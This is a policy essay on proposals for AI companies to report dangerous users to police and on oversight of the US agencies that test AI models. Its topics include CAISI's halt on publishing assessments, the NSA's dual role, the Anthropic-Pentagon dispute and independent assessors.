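Companies currently set their own thresholds for reporting users. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic says it would report users whose malicious purpose was clear, and shares other findings when it thinks this is appropriate. Google's general policy on user data allows it to inform a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm.

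Bruno (2026) points out in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and invade people's privacy, but if companies keep their thresholds for reporting private, nobody outside can check whether the system works.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, is meant to avoid both problems. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should tell the national police that a user may kill or seriously harm someone. If a user expressed an intention to hurt others, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* adds that services would have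 to be open about their thresholds for reporting.

That openness would be a real improvement, but guidelines are weaker than a duty, and these would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reported that officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. Parliament was still considering the bill in September.

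Before the bill appeared, Geist (2026) objected to compulsory reporting in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. Canada's previous online safety bill had deliberately excluded private messages and had not generally required companies to search for harmful content. He argued that conversations with a chatbot are more like private messages than public posts, so a duty to find dangerous ones would bring back the surveillance that lawmakers had rejected. This is a strong argument against making companies search, but a weaker one against requiring them to report what they have already found, because the large companies monitor conversations anyway.

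An American law would face the same choice, and the Fourth Amendment is another reason not to require companies to search. Courts have generally accepted the child-abuse law partly because it requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. But a company could avoid having to report by searching less.

Senator Hassan has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement, according to IBTimes UK. Illegal activity would be a poor threshold because it would cover someone who admitted buying cannabis but could miss someone asking increasingly specific questions about nerve agents, who may not have committed a crime yet. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering mandatory reporting, but of incidents such as breaches and jailbreaks rather than of dangerous users.

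Fines can also make companies report too much. American banks face penalties if they don't report suspicious transactions, but they risk very little by reporting an innocent customer. Banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

The same could happen with AI. In the earlier example, suppose that fear of a fine led reviewers to refer 1% of false alerts to the police instead of 0.1%, and every true alert instead of 90%. The police would receive one more true referral and 90 more false ones.

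The best rule would probably be a narrow duty for companies to report a user once a human reviewer has concluded that the user poses a credible threat to life, including through a weapon that might take months to build. The law could protect companies that make honest mistakes about whether to report, so that neither reporting nor staying silent is always the safer choice for them. It would also have to permit disclosure in slow-moving cases that might not count as emergencies under the 1986 Act. The rule would still miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

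## Keeping the agencies accountable

The agencies that vet AI models also need oversight. They could hide findings that the public needs, put their own interests first, punish a company the president dislikes, or use their access to read what people type into the models. Of these risks, excessive secrecy had the strongest evidence by November 2026. Nothing public suggests that an agency has used a testing agreement to read users' conversations, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

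### The publication halt

The clearest sign of too much secrecy is that an agency keeps testing models but stops reporting the results. Hindustan Times reported that Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, and that CAISI then kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

Senator Budd (2026) objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. His argument was mostly about competition. He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked for findings to be published "to the extent possible", which leaves room to keep dangerous weapons results secret.

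Publication has only partly resumed. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, and they updated it on 12 August. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad given the July releases, but it fits the record since August. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

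CAISI does not seem to have published a report devoted to an American model since the halt. But the gap began before the halt, since CAISI's last known reports on American models date from late 2024, and both evaluations Budd cited were of DeepSeek models. The June instruction therefore stopped less than it appears to have, at least for American models.

The reports on Chinese models have also become less informative. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report names the American models used for comparison, but the text on Kimi K3 mentions only "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and there is no public sign that he got any.

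Outsiders have also failed to get the rules of the voluntary testing program. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a freedom of information request. In September the group narrowed its request to a few items, including the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the documents naming the trusted partners.

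On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

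The government claimed three exemptions for the framework: that it was classified, protected by another law, and privileged, which usually covers internal deliberation or legal advice. The privilege claim looks weak if the document is final, because courts generally don't let agencies treat a finished policy as deliberation. But the government needs to win on only one exemption, and judges rarely second-guess a decision to classify.

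### What can be published safely

The argument for secrecy is stronger for weapons tests than for most government research. If CAISI announced that one chatbot explained a step in making a nerve agent better than its rivals did, it would tell attackers which chatbot to use and what to ask. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order's secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the hacking test stops adversaries from working out what the government can detect.

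That argument is a much better reason to withhold details than to withhold conclusions. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put a private set of sensitive biology questions to several models. They published how often each model fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not the questions or answers. This let readers learn that GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, without revealing much to an attacker.

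CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. This made the results safer to publish but less useful, because a model that gave confident but wrong answers about biology would look as dangerous as one that gave correct answers.

CAISI's official role is another reason to doubt that it needs a general halt. According to NIST, the center leads *unclassified* evaluations, including on biosecurity and chemical weapons. Unclassified results can still be too dangerous to publish, but officials should have to justify withholding each one. The table suggests a rule they could apply.

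| Information | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which models an agency tested, for which risks and for how long | At once | It helps nobody build anything |
| The type of test, the assumed adversary, the number of participants and the margin of error | At once | Outside scientists can judge whether the test was any good |
| Overall results for a closed model | After the developer has fixed the problem | An early result would advertise the weakest product |
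| Overall results for an open-weight model | Soon after release, in broad terms | No fix is coming, and laboratories and DNA suppliers need the warning |
| Questions, transcripts and the steps at which a model helped | Never publicly; to reviewers with clearances | They could guide an attacker |

### The NSA as judge and customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August 2026 that his agency wanted "access to all the models". The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing it for security. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

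The agency's double role as an evaluator and user of models could bias its judgment in either direction. A company with a covered model may give the government up to 30 days of early access, so officials who want to try new models have a reason to set the threshold for coverage low. Officials who already rely on a model have a reason to play down its dangers. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it in June, so they know that a strict decision can cut off a model they use.

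Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA has experimentally used versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This is evidence that the agency has two interests, but it doesn't show that the agency has made a biased finding. Better evidence of bias would be a threshold that changed when the NSA wanted a particular model, or software flaws that the agency kept for its own use after testers found them during vetting. The public can't see either because the threshold and the results are classified.

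The NSA's record gives some reason to worry. In 2006 NIST adopted a standard, written with the NSA's help, for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of its methods, and NIST withdrew that method the following year. NIST's reputation suffered because it had trusted an agency that breaks codes as well as protecting them.

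The NSA's defenders can reply that the people who use a capability understand it best. An experienced government hacker can tell whether a model has found a serious flaw or a trivial one, and a civilian tester might not be able to. For the same reason, weapons designers at the national laboratories are the best judges of a model's answers about nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for including them in the testing, but it doesn't follow that they should make the final decision.

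The conflict is much smaller in chemistry and biology. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023, so no American agency has a lawful reason to want a model that is good at making either. Testing models for nuclear risk raises a conflict closer to the NSA's, because the laboratories that would do the testing also use AI in weapons research.

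The NSA could partly remedy this by giving the vetting to its Cybersecurity Directorate, which defends networks. The directorate's testers could withhold their findings from the staff who break into foreign systems until the developer had had time to fix the flaws. This would be hard to enforce from outside the agency. The NSA merged its defensive and offensive directorates in 2016 and did not set up a separate defensive one again until 2019.

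### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract, when the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". This conflicted with the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. In February 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. It also moved to make its own vendors cut ties with the company.

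Anthropic sued, and by August two rulings had gone against the designation, though a related case was still pending.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern about the contract, because a military needs to know that it can use a supplier's product in a crisis. Some officials thought Anthropic's conditions proved the company was unreliable. But the department could have dealt with that by buying from someone else. Its claim that the company was a security risk is hard to reconcile with the NSA's use of Mythos. Axios reported that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security.

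This dispute was about procurement, not vetting, but companies worry that a hostile official could do something similar through a test. Anthropic could challenge the designation in open court, but a company would struggle to challenge a finding that rested on a secret benchmark. The sign of such abuse would be officials treating similar test results differently depending on whose model it is.

June's restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the best candidate so far, since Anthropic says that other public models could do the same things. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Allies of the administration deny that the feud played any part. The White House also got OpenAI, which had no such feud, to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

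A single restriction isn't enough to tell whether officials restricted Anthropic first because of a feud. If they had picked at random from the five companies that have agreements with CAISI, Anthropic would have had a 20% chance of being restricted first. Even without a feud, its chance was probably higher than that, because its models were unusually good at hacking.

CAISI's leadership has also been under pressure. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had been in charge for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In a letter asking the commerce secretary to justify both departures, Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both men, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. The evidence of political interference is therefore much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

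Political pressure can protect a company as well as punish one. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects linked to him, and can plead their case with him directly. Protecting a company may be the greater danger for weapons risk, because nobody would fix the model if an official buried a real finding, while an exaggerated finding would cost the company money.

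Agencies could make both kinds of favoritism harder. They could set the thresholds before testing and hide the developer's name from the experts who grade the answers, much as Amazon's graders did not know which plans had involved AI. They could also give the developer written reasons for the decision and let it appeal to officials outside the department that made it. These measures would not bind a president who wanted a different result unless Congress wrote them into law.

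Five Democratic senators asked for such a law in August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. That commercial argument may persuade some members of Congress who care less about Anthropic.

### From testing to surveillance

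Testers need access to a company's model but not to its users' conversations. An agency's requests could still expand gradually. It might ask for examples of real misuse to make its tests more realistic, then ask who wrote them, and eventually expect a regular supply. Warning signs would include an agreement that covers usage logs as well as the model, or a tester who also works on investigations.

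The NNSA's work with Anthropic is a better precedent. Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations, so it built its nuclear classifier from synthetic prompts, and the classifier was still useful. But CAISI and the companies have not published their full agreements, and the rules of the voluntary program are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the agreements or the program exclude user data.

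Hickok objects that the June order gives the NSA early access to systems trained on huge amounts of personal information but does not mention privacy or civil liberties. The information inside a model is probably the smaller worry, since anyone can query a public model. Stored conversations are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics.

The best defense of the present arrangement is that an intelligence agency wanting a particular person's conversations can already seek a warrant or a surveillance order, so it has no lawful need to get them through a testing agreement. Kosiba also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law.

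Agencies' internal checks have failed before, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. Under a surveillance law passed in 2008, the NSA collected messages from Google, Microsoft and other companies. It could target only foreigners abroad, but it also collected Americans' messages to them. According to a court opinion released in 2023, FBI staff broke the bureau's own rules in more than 278,000 searches of information collected under that law.

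Separating testers from investigators would be the most useful protection. The FBI could give testers profiles based on past plots, but the testers would pass nothing back about individual users. Companies would send referrals to a different office, under the usual legal rules. The separation would also protect prosecutions, because a court might treat a company's search as the government's own if an agency had prompted it.

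The current arrangements make that separation harder to keep. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as promising a partnership between the Justice Department's task force and the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force and is also the Director of National Intelligence, so one official connects AI policy, the intelligence agencies and the prosecutors. However, neither body is known to hold any users' conversations.

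Barring testers from sharing anything with criminal investigators would be dangerous too. In August 2001, FBI staff misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence from criminal cases and kept a criminal investigator out of the search for a man who went on to hijack one of the planes on 11 September. Testers who come across a threat to someone's life should be able to report it in writing to a named official, so that an inspector can later check how often they make such reports.

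Software could reduce the need to share conversations. With methods like those CAISI is studying with OpenMined, a tester could in principle count the conversations a weapons classifier had flagged without reading any of them. NIST gives workplace productivity as an example of what the research might measure, so it may be some time before anyone applies these methods to weapons risk.

### Independent assessors

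The most detailed proposal for an outside check is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Outside organizations run these centers for the government under long-term contracts. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centers already have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria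 for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to covered models.

Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would reveal nothing about weapons. The proposed assessors, however, would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors the centers Liu names. The NSA itself sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor funded by the agency it is checking may catch technical errors but is less likely to object to a biased threshold.

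The Associated Press notes that a developer can limit the access of evaluators it hires, or stop using them. It would be safer for the assessor to have a contract lasting several years and to report to a different department from the one that makes the decision.

Liu's proposal covers hacking, but it would also work well for weapons testing. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded centers too, under the Energy Department. Livermore's biologists could check a finding by CAISI, and CAISI could check whether a laboratory had tested a model competently. The main drawback would be the added time, so in a review limited to 30 days, the two teams would have to work at the same time.

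### Congress and the watchdogs

Assessors can check whether a finding is right, but someone else has to check what officials do with it.

| Who checks | What they could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Policy, budgets and, in closed session, classified results | Interest depends on which party is in charge |
| Inspectors general | Classified files inside their own department | The president can try to dismiss them |
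| GAO | A finding's whole route from one department to another | Slow, and short of weapons scientists |
| Courts | Whether an agency broke the law | Someone has to know enough to sue |

Hickok points out that the June order does not require an unclassified report to Congress. Biden's 2024 memorandum wasn't much better, since the annual reports on testing went to the president. A useful public report would give the number of models tested for each kind of weapon, the number of serious findings and how long the developers took to fix them. It could do so without naming a model or describing a method. The five senators suggested a suitable format in August, when they asked for an unclassified answer on the administration's policy, with a classified annex if necessary.

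Some Republicans also want more oversight. In September, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation, writing that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years. An annual report required by law would be more dependable than a short series of hearings, because it would continue after the majority changed.

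Inspectors general can find things that outsiders can't. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, after reading the secret files, published a detailed account of 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. An inspector general could check in the same way whether a testing office had received users' conversations or changed a finding after a call from the White House.

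Inspectors general are not secure in their jobs. President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. Each inspector general also covers only one department, while a single weapons finding might pass through Energy, Commerce and Defense.

GAO can follow a finding across all three. A congressional committee can ask it for an audit even though, as Hickok notes, the June order gives it no role. GAO has had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies, but Congress has also sometimes not asked it to audit them. David Walker, then the head of GAO, testified in 2008 that his staff had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because lawmakers weren't sending requests. A committee could ask for a regular audit of how AI models are tested for weapons risk without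 a new law.
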